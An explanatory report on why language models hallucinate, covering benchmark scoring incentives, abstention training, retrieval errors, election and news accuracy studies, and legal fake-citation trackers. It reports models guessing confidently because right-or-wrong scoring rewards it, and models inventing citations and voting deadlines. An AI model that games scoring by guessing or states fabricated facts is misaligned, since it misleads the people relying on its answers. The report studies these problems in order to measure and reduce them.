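"Why Language Models Hallucinate" uses the trigram model, common in the 1980s and 1990s, as an example of how a model's design can cause errors. A trigram model predicts each word from only the two before it. "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" both end in "out of", so the model has no basis for choosing between "her mind" and "his mind". It will be wrong on such pairs at least half the time, however much text it is trained on. Modern models have a milder version of this problem when they count the letters in a word, because they process text in chunks that are usually longer than a letter. Better designs can fix such errors,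 but they can't supply a fact that was never written down, such as a person's birthday.

### Why right-or-wrong marking rewards guesses

The minimum hallucination rate for base models does not apply to the assistants that most people use instead. *Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI's summary of the research, says that hallucinations are avoidable because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. It also says that improving accuracy will not eliminate them, because accuracy cannot reach 100% when some questions have no answer that anyone could find.

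The calibrated model that Kalai and colleagues construct in their proof illustrates the same point. It reproduces every birthday in its training text and treats all the missing ones differently, so it has the information it needs to abstain. It still fills in random dates, because real text usually gives a date at that point and a calibrated model has to do so equally often. Adding examples of "I don't know" to the training text doesn't solve this, since the model will abstain only as often as the text does. To abstain more often, it has to imitate the text less closely.

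Later training can bring this about, and Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that several methods already reduce hallucination considerably. They argue that guessing persists because of how developers score the results. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". Suppose a model has 1,000 questions left and a 10% chance of being right on each. If it guesses, it can expect about 100 points, along with about 900 false statements that lose it no points. If it abstains, it gets no points. Under this scoring, guessing has a higher expected score than abstaining whenever the model has any chance of being right.

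A penalty for errors can make guessing lower a model's expected score. If a correct answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses L points, the expected score for answering with confidence q is q − (1 − q) × L. An examiner can choose any confidence threshold t and set L = t/(1 − t), which makes the expected score positive exactly when q is greater than t.

| Answering pays above | Penalty per error | Expected score at 10% confidence | At 60% | At 80% |
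|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 50% | 1 | −0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 75% | 3 | −2.6 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 90% | 9 | −8.0 | −3.0 | −1.0 |

Penalties of this sort are an old idea in human exams, but AI leaderboards rarely use them. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential evaluations and found only one, WildBench, that gives any credit for expressing uncertainty. Even under WildBench's marking guide, an unhelpful "I don't know" could score lower (3 or 4 out of 10) than a fair answer containing hallucinations (5 or 6).

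Accuracy alone doesn't show how often a model states falsehoods, because a model can also decline to answer. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. The newer GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined to answer the rest. A buyer comparing only accuracy would choose o4-mini, which made almost four times as many false statements. When the instructions said that errors carried no penalty, GPT-5-mini guessed too and got 21.8% right, slightly more than o4-mini's 20.2%. GPT-5-mini therefore had at least as much knowledge as o4-mini, and scored lower in the first test because it declined more questions.

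### Telling the model how errors count

How confident a model should be before answering depends on the use. As Kalai and colleagues point out, inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the weight limit of a lift. They propose "open-rubric" tests, in which the question includes the marking scheme. For example, a right answer might earn full credit, a wrong answer none and "I don't know" 75%. This creates the same incentive as a penalty of 3 points per error. A good model should guess freely when there is no penalty for errors and become more cautious as the penalty rises.

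To test the idea, they applied a simple remedy for hallucination to four models. Each model answers every SimpleQA question twice and then judges whether the two answers agree. If the answers agree, it gives the first one, and otherwise it abstains. The table shows the average score per question without and with the remedy.

| Model | Ordinary accuracy, no rubric stated | Told that errors are free | Told to expect a penalty of 1 |
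|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The remedy reduced false statements in all four models, but it also reduced their ordinary accuracy. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the remedy. When the rubric was stated, the remedy improved every score.

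The small gains in the middle column provide little evidence about abstention. Abstaining is pointless when errors carry no penalty, so for that condition Kalai and colleagues changed the remedy and had the model choose the better of its two answers. The gains there show that a second attempt helps. The remedy raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.28 even when the examiners deducted a point per error without telling the models. Stating the rubric separately helps by letting the model adjust. Without the remedy, GPT-5 scored 0.05 when it didn't know about the penalty and 0.18 when it did.

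The adjustment was too small, though. When the stated penalty for an error was 3 or 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the remedy, so they would have done better by refusing every question. Answering too often despite the stated penalty suggests that they overestimated their chances of being right.

The experiment doesn't show that leaderboards caused the models to hallucinate. Nobody trained a model on open rubrics, and Kalai and colleagues have no record of developers rejecting a more cautious model because its accuracy was lower. Developers probably do this, given how prominently companies advertise benchmark scores, but the paper demonstrates only the incentive, not its effect. Customers also don't usually say how confident an assistant should be before it answers. An operator can put a threshold in the assistant's instructions, but would have to work out how much harm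 a wrong answer would do.

### AA-Omniscience and two ways to score well

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs a benchmark that penalises errors. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version. An automated system wrote questions from authoritative sources and filtered out those that were ambiguous or too easy. One question in the benchmark asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, in million Btu per short ton. The right answer is 24.8, while "25" counts as partially correct and "28.0" as wrong. Models answer without documents or tools, and the instructions tell them to answer only if they are confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong.

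The current version, 1.1, has 3,000 questions, half as many as the original. It covers 42 topics in business, health, law, software engineering, the sciences and the humanities. According to the methodology page of Artificial Analysis, the company removed questions that had become too easy, along with the 600 that it had published, then added new ones and corrected others. A second AI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, grades each answer as correct (c), partially correct (p), incorrect (i) or not attempted (a). From these counts come three measures:

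- accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)
- net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)
- hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

The net score uses the marking scheme with a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, so answering raises the expected score when confidence is above 50%. The hallucination rate measures how often the model states a falsehood when it doesn't give the right answer.

In the December 2026 results on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, 79%, and the highest net score, 67. The difference implies that it gives false answers to about 12% of the questions, more than half of the 21% it doesn't answer correctly. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, at its medium effort setting, has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%.

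Figures for other models appear in Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026). The table combines the two sets of results. Some entries are calculated from rounded published figures.

| Model and effort setting | Right, per 100 questions | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 79 | 12 | 9 | about 57% | 67 |
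| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58 | 5 | 37 | 11% | 54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | about 65 | 17 | 17 | 50% | 48 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 | 4% | 46 |

Fable 5.2 ranks first because it gets so many questions right that the penalty for its errors doesn't cancel its advantage. Argon gets fewer than half of the questions right but makes only about two false statements per hundred questions. If the pretraining floor applied to finished products, a model with such large gaps in its knowledge would have to make far more false statements.

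Which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. With the figures in the table, Fable 5.2 is ahead of Carbon at high effort until a wrong answer does nearly three times as much harm as a right answer does good, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of about 75%. Above that threshold, Carbon is better. A student revising for a quiz is probably below it, but a company whose customers act on quoted prices could well be above it, especially if its staff can answer the questions that the model declines. This comparison assumes that the models' behaviour stays fixed, and either might behave differently if told the actual penalty.

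A low hallucination rate doesn't require much knowledge. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, had the third-lowest rate in December, at 8%. A program that answered "I don't know" to everything would have a hallucination rate of zero and a net score of zero. Only three of the 36 models that Jackson and colleagues tested in 2025 had a net score above zero, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, reached 4.8. Scores on the two versions aren't strictly comparable, but most models score lower on version 1.1, so easier questions don't explain the rise to 67 in about a year.

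The hallucination rate can also get worse when a model improves. Suppose that, out of every hundred questions, Fable 5.2 learned the answer to one it had previously declined. It would make as many false statements as before, but the number of questions it failed to answer correctly would fall from 21 to 20 per hundred, so its hallucination rate would rise from about 57% to 60%. Artificial Analysis's overall Intelligence Index gives accuracy a weight of 10% and avoiding hallucination a weight of 5%, so learning the extra answers would slightly lower Fable 5.2's index. The share of all questions that get a false answer is a safer figure for an operator to track.

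A model's hallucination rate also depends on its effort setting. Carbon's rate was 11% at high effort in October and 4% at medium effort in December, so operators need to check that a model's score was measured at the setting they plan to use.

### Training a model to abstain

Developers can reward abstention during training without waiting for public benchmarks to change. Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tried this with two small models in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many answers and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. A right answer earned 1 point and a wrong answer lost 1. The reward for "I don't know", r, varied between training runs. Answering has a higher expected score than abstaining when the model's confidence is above (1 + r)/2.

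The first questions came from MedMCQA, a set of four-option multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams. Jha and colleagues added "I don't know" as a fifth option. The table gives the percentages of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions after training.

| Reward for abstaining | Answering pays above | Qwen-3-4B: right / wrong / abstained | Granite-3.3-2B: right / wrong / abstained |
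|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0 | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5 | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7.0 |
| 0 | 50% | 55.7 / 27.0 / 16.0 | 15.0 / 6.0 / 78.0 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41.0 | 0 / 0 / 100 |

The models responded to the incentive much as the arithmetic predicts. A blind guess among four options is right 25% of the time, so a model gains nothing by abstaining at a reward of −0.5, and neither model ever abstained at that reward.

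Before this training, and without the option to abstain, Qwen answered 67.5% of the questions correctly and 32.5% incorrectly. At the highest reward, it answered only 10.3% incorrectly, but its correct answers also fell, to 48% of the questions. It lost nearly one right answer for every wrong one it avoided. Of the answers it still gave, 82% were right, up from 67.5%, so the abstentions weren't random. The billing company would misquote far fewer fees, but its staff would have to handle many more questions, including many the assistant would have answered correctly.

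Granite did worse. At a reward of 0.3 it abstained from every question, which made it useless. In a sense this was the right response to the reward, because answering scored better than abstaining only if the answer was more than 65% likely to be right. Granite was originally right less than half the time, so if its confidence didn't separate right answers from wrong ones, it would score best by always abstaining. How well a model's confidence separates the two therefore limits what any reward for abstaining can achieve.

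Open-ended questions were harder. On a set of competition mathematics problems, Granite almost never said "I don't know" before reinforcement learning, so the training had no abstentions to reward and the trained model never abstained. Jha and colleagues got around this by first training Granite on medical questions with a random 30% of the answers replaced by "I don't know". After reinforcement learning, it got 35% of the mathematics problems right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 39%. Granite with no extra training, given only the option to abstain, got 46% right and 54% wrong. Teaching the model to abstain on the questions it had got wrong worked less well than random replacement, apparently because it produced too many abstentions for later training to undo.

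These experiments used test sets of around 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little. The models were also tiny by current standards. Larger models may lose less by abstaining, as Qwen did compared with Granite, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

### An explanation from inside the model

Kalai and colleagues treat the model as a black box and ask what its training rewards, while other researchers look for the cause in the model's internal workings. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined which parts of a model push it towards answering and which towards abstaining. The study tested ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on both answerable and unanswerable questions.

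A language model processes text in layers, and the components of each layer add their results to a running total. The model uses the final total to score every word that could come next. Nguyen and colleagues calculated a margin by taking the highest score among words that begin an answer and subtracting the highest among words that begin an abstention, such as "Unsure". A positive margin means the model is about to answer, and the margin's sign matched what the model did in 97.6% of cases. Because the components' results are added together, the researchers could also work out how much each component contributed to the margin.

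When an answerable and an unanswerable question were paired at random, the margin was lower for the unanswerable one about 81% of the time, so the models contained information about which questions they couldn't answer. Yet the margin was positive for 27% of the unanswerable questions, which meant the model was set to answer them. This share ranged from 11% in the best model to 41% in the worst.

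Nguyen and colleagues looked for the components responsible by attaching an adjustable gate to each one and observing which gates stayed open or closed under pressure to do the opposite. In a typical model, about 5% of the components were involved in the decision. The components that favoured answering acted in earlier layers, and those that favoured abstaining acted later and were often too weak to outweigh the accumulated effect. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that this kind of hallucination is a failure of control, since the model has the relevant information but doesn't use it.

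This is compatible with the incentive account. Pretraining on text that mostly gives answers, followed by tests that reward guesses, could easily produce a model with a strong, early push to answer. The calibrated model in the proof by Kalai and colleagues also separates known facts from missing ones but still invents dates. However, Nguyen and colleagues didn't trace how the imbalance arose during training, so the link remains a guess. Some of their questions also concern things nobody can know, and others come with a passage that lacks the answer, so the results may not carry over to obscure facts the model never learned, such as a person's birthday.

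The two accounts suggest different remedies. Nguyen and colleagues trained a small separate program to decide, from the components' activity, whether the model should answer. Its decisions were right 12.2 percentage points more often than decisions based on the model's own margin, and it cut unnecessary abstentions by more than half. It also worked on models of 27 to 35 billion parameters without retraining them. The method requires access to a model's internals, which companies that offer closed models generally don't provide.

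Nguyen and colleagues amplified the components that favour abstaining by as much as a factor of a thousand, but the models still answered nearly as many unanswerable questions as before. Amplifying the components that favour answering by a factor of ten eliminated almost all unnecessary abstentions.

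## Errors that remain when the model is given sources

When a model abstains, the customer avoids a false answer but still doesn't know the fee. Operators therefore usually give the model the facts it lacks. In retrieval-augmented generation, a search program finds documents related to the question, either in the company's own files or on the open web, and adds them to the model's input. The model then writes its answer from them. The documents can supply facts the model never learned, but the answer then depends on several steps, and each can fail differently.

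### One billing question, step by step

Suppose a customer asks the billing assistant, "Will I have to pay if I change my plan?" Since April, the company has charged £10 for moving to a cheaper plan in the first year of a contract, and nothing for other changes. Before April, every change cost £15.

The assistant starts with a search, which can find only what the company has stored. If nobody uploaded the April policy, the search will return the old one and the assistant will quote £15, an answer that is supported by its source but wrong. The company could prevent this error with a better filing routine, but not with a better model.

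The next step is selecting the text to give the model. Search programs usually split documents into short passages and rank them by how closely they match the question. The top passage may come from the tariff for business customers, which uses almost the same words. Or it may be the right paragraph without the following one, which limits the fee to the first year. In either case, the model doesn't receive text it needed, even though the company had it on file.

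A model that receives the right passage can still misread it. If the passage says a fee applies only in the first year of a contract, the model might count that year from the customer's last plan change and tell someone who joined five years ago that the fee applies.

The model can also add claims that aren't in its sources. "The fee will appear on your next bill" sounds like part of the policy and is true of many phone companies, but this policy doesn't specify when the company collects the fee. The added claim might be true, but the customer can't tell it apart from the claims that come from the policy.

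Finally, the assistant may cite a source that doesn't support its sentence. For example, it may state the fee but link to the page on cancelling a contract. Even if the fee is right, a customer who follows the link can't confirm it.

The operator needs to know which step failed because the remedies differ. Comparing the answer with the passages the model received reveals misreadings and added claims. It won't reveal that a policy is outdated, since the answer and the passage agree.

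### The same models with search on and off

*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 950 opening questions about legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. One question describes a mechanic on trial for assault and asks whether a witness may repeat what the mechanic said the night before. Another model wrote natural follow-up questions to the answers, so every conversation had three turns. The instructions required the tested models to give a citation for each factual claim.

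To limit costs, Fan and colleagues used 100 opening questions in each of the first three domains and checked up to five claims per answer. An automated judge looked up each citation, opened the full text where it could, and checked whether the source existed and supported the claim. A claim that failed either check counted as a hallucination. Programming answers rarely cite sources, so the judge instead looked for software packages and functions that don't exist, and counted the whole answer as a hallucination if it found even one.

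The table gives hallucination rates without and with web search, in per cent.

| Domain | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.2-thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 44.8 → 33.0 | 33.5 → 35.6 |
| Research questions | 84.0 → 29.6 | 75.3 → 52.6 |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6 → 29.2 | 74.0 → 48.8 |
| Programming | 25.7 → 29.0 | 32.2 → 15.8 |
| Average | 60.0 → 30.2 | 53.8 → 38.2 |

Search halved the average error rate for Opus and cut it by a little under a third for GPT-5.2. But with search, GPT-5.2 did no better on legal questions, and Opus did slightly worse at programming.

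Hallucination rates without search are very high partly because the models have to cite sources. A model citing from memory can make a true claim about a medicine but attach the wrong guideline, and the judge will count it as a hallucination. The figures therefore overstate how often these models are wrong about medicine, and some of the improvement from search comes from finding the right reference for a claim that was already true.

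Fan and colleagues found that, on the research questions, the share of claims whose source didn't exist or was wrongly described fell with search from 38.6% to 7.0% for Opus and from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2. Claims that the cited source didn't support were much more persistent, falling from 83.9% to 29.5% for Opus and only from 73.8% to 51.6% for GPT-5.2. In one example, a model cited a real paper about the SimpleQA benchmark for the claim that the benchmark's questions cover time-sensitive knowledge, but the paper states that the answers shouldn't change over time.

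One cause is that the models couldn't open PDFs from the links their searches returned, and many research papers are available mainly as PDFs. GPT-5.2 cited research papers more often, while Opus relied more on encyclopaedic pages, which probably explains much of the difference between them. GPT-5.2 arguably chose the better sources but couldn't read them. A company that keeps its tariffs in scanned PDFs may have the same problem.

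Errors also spread through a conversation. When answers required citations, hallucination rates rose in later turns, and between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in first answers reappeared in later ones. The model receives the whole conversation as input, including its own mistakes. In programming, the hallucination rate fell in later turns, apparently because the follow-up questions were narrower.

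On about 120 claims from ten research answers, the automated judge agreed with two human annotators 87.9% of the time about whether the source supported the claim. The annotators agreed with each other 92.5% of the time. Checking the ten answers took them about ten hours, which helps explain why researchers automate this work.

### Four tests of factuality

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) presents four tests developed mainly at Google. In the Search test, all models use the same search engine to answer 1,884 questions. These usually require combining several facts, for example to find the sum of the birth years of three Olympic boxers. In the Grounding test, models receive a document of up to 32,000 tokens (the chunks of text that models process) and must write a long answer based only on that document. In the Parametric test, models answer short questions from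 memory, and in the Multimodal test, they answer questions about images.

| Model, December 2025 | Overall | Grounding | Search | Parametric | Multimodal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8 | 69.0 | 83.8 | 76.4 | 46.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.1 | 74.2 | 63.9 | 63.2 | 46.9 |
| GPT-5 | 61.8 | 69.6 | 77.7 | 55.8 | 44.1 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 51.3 | 62.1 | 73.2 | 30.6 | 39.2 |

When Google DeepMind launched the *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025), it noted that all 15 models scored below 70% overall. The overall score is an average of four quite different tests, and the image questions pull it down. It also counts unanswered questions as failures, so these scores don't mean that the models state falsehoods 30% of the time. On the Search test, Gemini 3 Pro declined 4.4% of the questions and got about 12% wrong. Claude 4.5 Opus answered fewer correctly but declined 16.9%, so it got only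 about 10% wrong.

A model can get better at searching while becoming less faithful to the documents it is given. Gemini 3 Pro scored 20 points higher than its predecessor on Search but five points lower on Grounding, a difference larger than the margins of error. An operator who switches the assistant to a new model because of its better overall score could therefore get more unsupported claims about the same policy documents.

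The top scores had risen only slightly by March 2026, according to The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026). GPT-5.2 led on Grounding with 76.2%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led on Search with 85.6% and on Parametric with 78.9%.

### Answers for voters and news readers

Before the US midterm elections in November 2026, the consultancy Dewey Square Group tested seven chatbots on real voters' questions for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. McQue reported the results for the US broadcaster NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026). In October, 13.9% of the answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the story, *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026). The errors in 5.9% of answers could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline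 or going to vote on the wrong day.

Error rates varied more by chatbot than by question. Claude gave wrong or outdated information one time in three, Copilot one time in four and ChatGPT one time in ten. If each chatbot answered the same number of questions, the other four must have had an average error rate of about 7%. In one of the errors, Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones.

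Anthropic replied that the researchers had done part of the test through its developer interface, so some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. The nonprofit said it had compared answers from that interface and the web version and found them similar. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers. OpenAI objected to an experiment that "intentionally seeks to elicit a particular response", probably meaning NPR's separate test, in which reporters pressed chatbots to suggest candidates. Anthropic's objection matters more for the 13.9% figure because it concerns whether the researchers tested the product voters use.

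The reported figures don't separate errors caused by failed searches from those caused by misread pages, but the study does show that the chatbots generally turned to less trustworthy sites when asked about criticisms made by candidates' opponents. The States United Democracy Center tested ChatGPT and Google's AI and found that they directed voters to their state's official election website less than half the time. The choice of sources can also be manipulated. NPR reported that political campaigns and influence groups publish material in the hope that chatbots will pass it on to voters.

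The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, worked with the BBC on a larger study of answers about news, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. They rated about 3,000 answers and found a significant problem in 45% of them, according to Particle.news' *Global Study Finds AI Assistants Misstate News in Nearly Half of Responses*. Serious sourcing errors affected 31% of answers, and major inaccuracies or outdated facts affected 20%. Gemini had significant problems in about three-quarters of its answers, mostly because of missing or incorrect citations.

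DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, an announcement by a participating broadcaster, describes the 45% as cases in which assistants "misrepresent news content". That overstates the finding, because an entirely true answer could be counted if its sourcing was bad enough. The 20% with accuracy problems is the more relevant figure for a reader who only wants to know what happened. Publishers also have good reason to care about the 31% with sourcing problems, since readers who see a false claim attributed to a broadcaster may blame the broadcaster. The study's companion toolkit from the EBU and BBC lists many sourcing failures, including invented links, false claims about whether a source is available, and syndicated stories credited to the wrong outlet.

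These results are more than a year old, and all four products have changed since. The EBU (2025) said in its press release that it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis.

### Legal research and invented cases

Legal research tools that search real cases and statutes still hallucinate. Magesh and colleagues tested leading tools in a 2025 article in the *Journal of Empirical Legal Studies* and found hallucination rates of 17% to 33%, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). General-purpose models with web search did no better on Fan and colleagues' legal questions, most of which came from that study. About a third of the models' claims failed, though the two tests count errors differently, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

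Errors are harder to measure outside tests. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a database of court decisions in cases where someone relied on material that AI had made up. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reports that it contained an estimated 712 decisions in December 2025, about 90% of them from that year. Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026) reports that it had 2,334 by 23 November 2026.

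The number of cases per quarter fell during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better models and tools, and doesn't think there are many cases, all things considered. Matthew Lee, a London barrister who keeps a similar list for the UK, is more concerned. In early 2025, he expected the technology to improve so much that invented citations would soon stop being a significant problem, but he concedes in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) that he was wrong.

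Charlotin's explanation is plausible, but the counts can't establish it. Lawyers may also have become more careful, or judges may have stopped mentioning every invented case. The counts for recent quarters are probably incomplete too. The database listed 2,184 cases on 12 October, according to the software company Vaquill AI, so it grew by about 150 in the following six weeks. The whole fourth quarter accounts for only 117 cases, so some of the additions were probably older decisions that Charlotin had just found.

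The counts also can't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings people prepared with AI. A case enters the database only if somebody noticed the problem and a court wrote about it. Charlotin says, in a description quoted in beSpacific's *AI Hallucination Cases*, that the database doesn't cover all fake citations or all use of AI in court. Its coverage is strongest for the United States, where court records are easier to obtain, so the fact that about two-thirds of the October entries were American doesn't show that American lawyers are more careless.

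*How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports that most of Charlotin's cases involve people representing themselves. Lee provisionally attributes 64% of the UK entries to people representing themselves and 18% to lawyers and law firms. Lee's list includes cases where AI use is suspected or disputed, and Lee warns that the percentages don't show which group makes more errors.

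The counts are also weak evidence of how well retrieval works. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports that people who filed hallucinated material had most often used chatbots, which may have answered without retrieving any sources. An invented case is the easiest error to catch, because a search for its name finds nothing, whereas someone has to read a real case to see that it doesn't support the argument. Charlotin records misrepresented sources as well as fabricated ones, but only after a court has noticed them. If retrieval replaces invented cases with misdescribed real ones, the recorded count could fall faster than the number of errors.

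### Why the scores disagree

The results above for systems with sources range from 10% wrong answers to 45% flawed ones, and the tests measure different things.

| Test | What counts as a failure | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| FACTS Search, Gemini 3 Pro | A short answer that is wrong or missing | 16% |
| FACTS Grounding, Gemini 3 Pro | A long answer with any unsupported claim, or one that avoids the request | 31% |
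| HalluHard with search, Opus 4.5 | Mostly single claims with a false or unsupportive citation | 30% |
| Voting logistics, seven chatbots | An answer with wrong or outdated information | 14% |
| News, four assistants | An answer with any significant problem, including poor sourcing | 45% |

A model's measured failure rate depends heavily on whether a test counts claims or whole answers. Suppose a model writes answers of 12 claims each, and the documents support 98% of its claims. If the errors are independent, about 78% of its answers will be free of unsupported claims (0.98¹²). Its failure rate would be 2% in a test that counts claims and 22% in one that counts answers. HalluHard's 30%, which counts claims, is therefore considerably worse than the similar figure for FACTS Grounding, which counts answers. Counting whole answers is the better choice for legal work, where one invented case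 can bring sanctions even if the other citations are sound. A benchmark for law firms could reasonably give no credit to a brief that cites an invented case.

Tests also use different judges. For the second version of FACTS Grounding, Cheng and colleagues kept the same questions and documents but replaced the AI models that grade the answers and revised the grading instructions. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 74.2% on this version, while LLM Stats' *FACTS Grounding* lists a preview version of the model at 87.8% on the original. The preview may have differed slightly from the final model, but most of the drop probably comes from stricter grading.

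Cheng and colleagues compared possible judges with human ratings of 320 answers, about 79% of which people considered grounded. The published error rates imply that Gemini 1.5 Pro, one of the original judges, accepted about 85% of the ungrounded answers. The new judges accepted fewer of them, about half for Gemini 2.5 Flash and a third for GPT-5, but they also rejected 17% and 27% of the grounded answers, respectively. At those error rates on the leaderboard, a model that never added an unsupported claim would score only about 78%, barely above GPT-5.2's score in March. This is a rough estimate because the error rates surely vary with the model being judged, but scores in the seventies may already be close to the highest possible with these judges.

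The difficulty of the questions matters at least as much. GPT-5 answered only about half of SimpleQA's short factual questions correctly from memory, but Fan and colleagues cite an accuracy of 95.1% for GPT-5-thinking with web search. About 3% of the benchmark's own answers may be wrong, so there is little left to gain. Search has almost solved questions like these, which have a short answer that appears on a single page. It has helped much less with long answers that combine several sources. In HalluHard, even the best configuration left about 30% of claims in such answers without proper support.

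A billing assistant with an up-to-date price list should rarely get the late fee wrong, because the fee is a single number on a single page. But a customer who asks why this month's bill is higher than last month's needs an explanation that combines two bills, a plan change and perhaps a price rise. The assistant could find every relevant document and still connect them incorrectly.

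## Why the same request can get different answers

Two customers with identical contracts and bills ask the billing assistant why this month's bill is higher. One gets the right explanation, while the other is told about a price rise that never happened. Even if the assistant retrieved the same documents both times, its answers can differ because the software chooses the model's words partly at random, a busy server rounds its calculations differently from a quiet one, and the customers may have worded the question differently. An operator needs a separate remedy for each cause.

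### Random sampling

A language model produces text one token at a time. At each step it calculates a score for every token in its vocabulary. The software turns the scores into probabilities, draws one token at random according to them, and adds it to the input for the next step. One different draw can change everything that follows. If the text so far is "Your bill is higher because", drawing "you" next will probably lead to an explanation of something the customer did, and drawing "we" to something the company did.

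A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. As Real Python, a site for programmers, explains, the software divides the scores by the temperature before converting them into probabilities. If token i has score zᵢ and the temperature is T, then

probability of token i = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Suppose only two tokens are plausible, with probabilities of 80% and 20% at a temperature of 1. At 0.5 the probabilities become 94% and 6%, and at 2 they become 67% and 33%. At zero the formula no longer works, so the software takes the token with the highest score, a method called greedy decoding.

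Random sampling is useful for writing slogans but not for quoting a late fee, so the usual advice is to set a low temperature for factual work. Operators can't always follow this advice, because some models don't let them switch sampling off. According to Real Python, Anthropic's interface rejects any temperature other than 1 for models released after Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's developer reference page says these models also don't support top-p and top-k, two related settings that restrict sampling to the likelier tokens. LiteLLM, which makes software for connecting applications to models, documents that Claude Fable 5.1 returns an error if a developer tries to change the temperature.

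### Rounding that depends on server load

Switching sampling off doesn't make the answers identical. Engineers at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab gave an open model, Qwen3-235B, the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared only 78 times (*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, 2025). All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and eight said "New York City". Messina and Scotta propose the name "background temperature" for this remaining variation in *Introducing Background Temperature to Characterise Hidden Randomness in Large Language Models* (2026).

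The same request can get different answers because of rounding. Computers store a model's numbers with a limited number of significant digits, so a sum can depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it gets 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000. Adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,000 plus 8 rounds to 1,010.

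A server that received exactly the same set of requests again would return the same answers. Engineers often blame differing answers on the many processor cores that work in parallel, because the order of additions could depend on which core finishes first. Thinking Machines Lab found this explanation mostly wrong for language models. Its engineers multiplied the same two tables of numbers 1,000 times on a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most large models, and got identical results each time.

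But the set of requests keeps changing. Servers process several customers' requests together in a batch, and the software picks the fastest way to divide up the sums for a batch of that size. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with four numbers. When a request is processed alone, two processors share its sum and calculate (a + b) + (c + d). When it is processed with others, one processor handles the whole sum and calculates ((a + b) + c) + d. The last digits of a customer's result can therefore change with the number of other people using the service. No information passes between customers, but none of them can control or even observe the load.

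A change in the last digits usually has no visible effect. But when the two highest-scoring tokens are almost tied, it can reverse their order, as *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy* (2026) explains. Later tokens are then computed from different inputs, so the two answers can diverge. *Vosti* (2026) lists server techniques besides batching that can cause this, including splitting a long prompt into pieces, reusing stored work from earlier requests, and computing several candidate tokens ahead.

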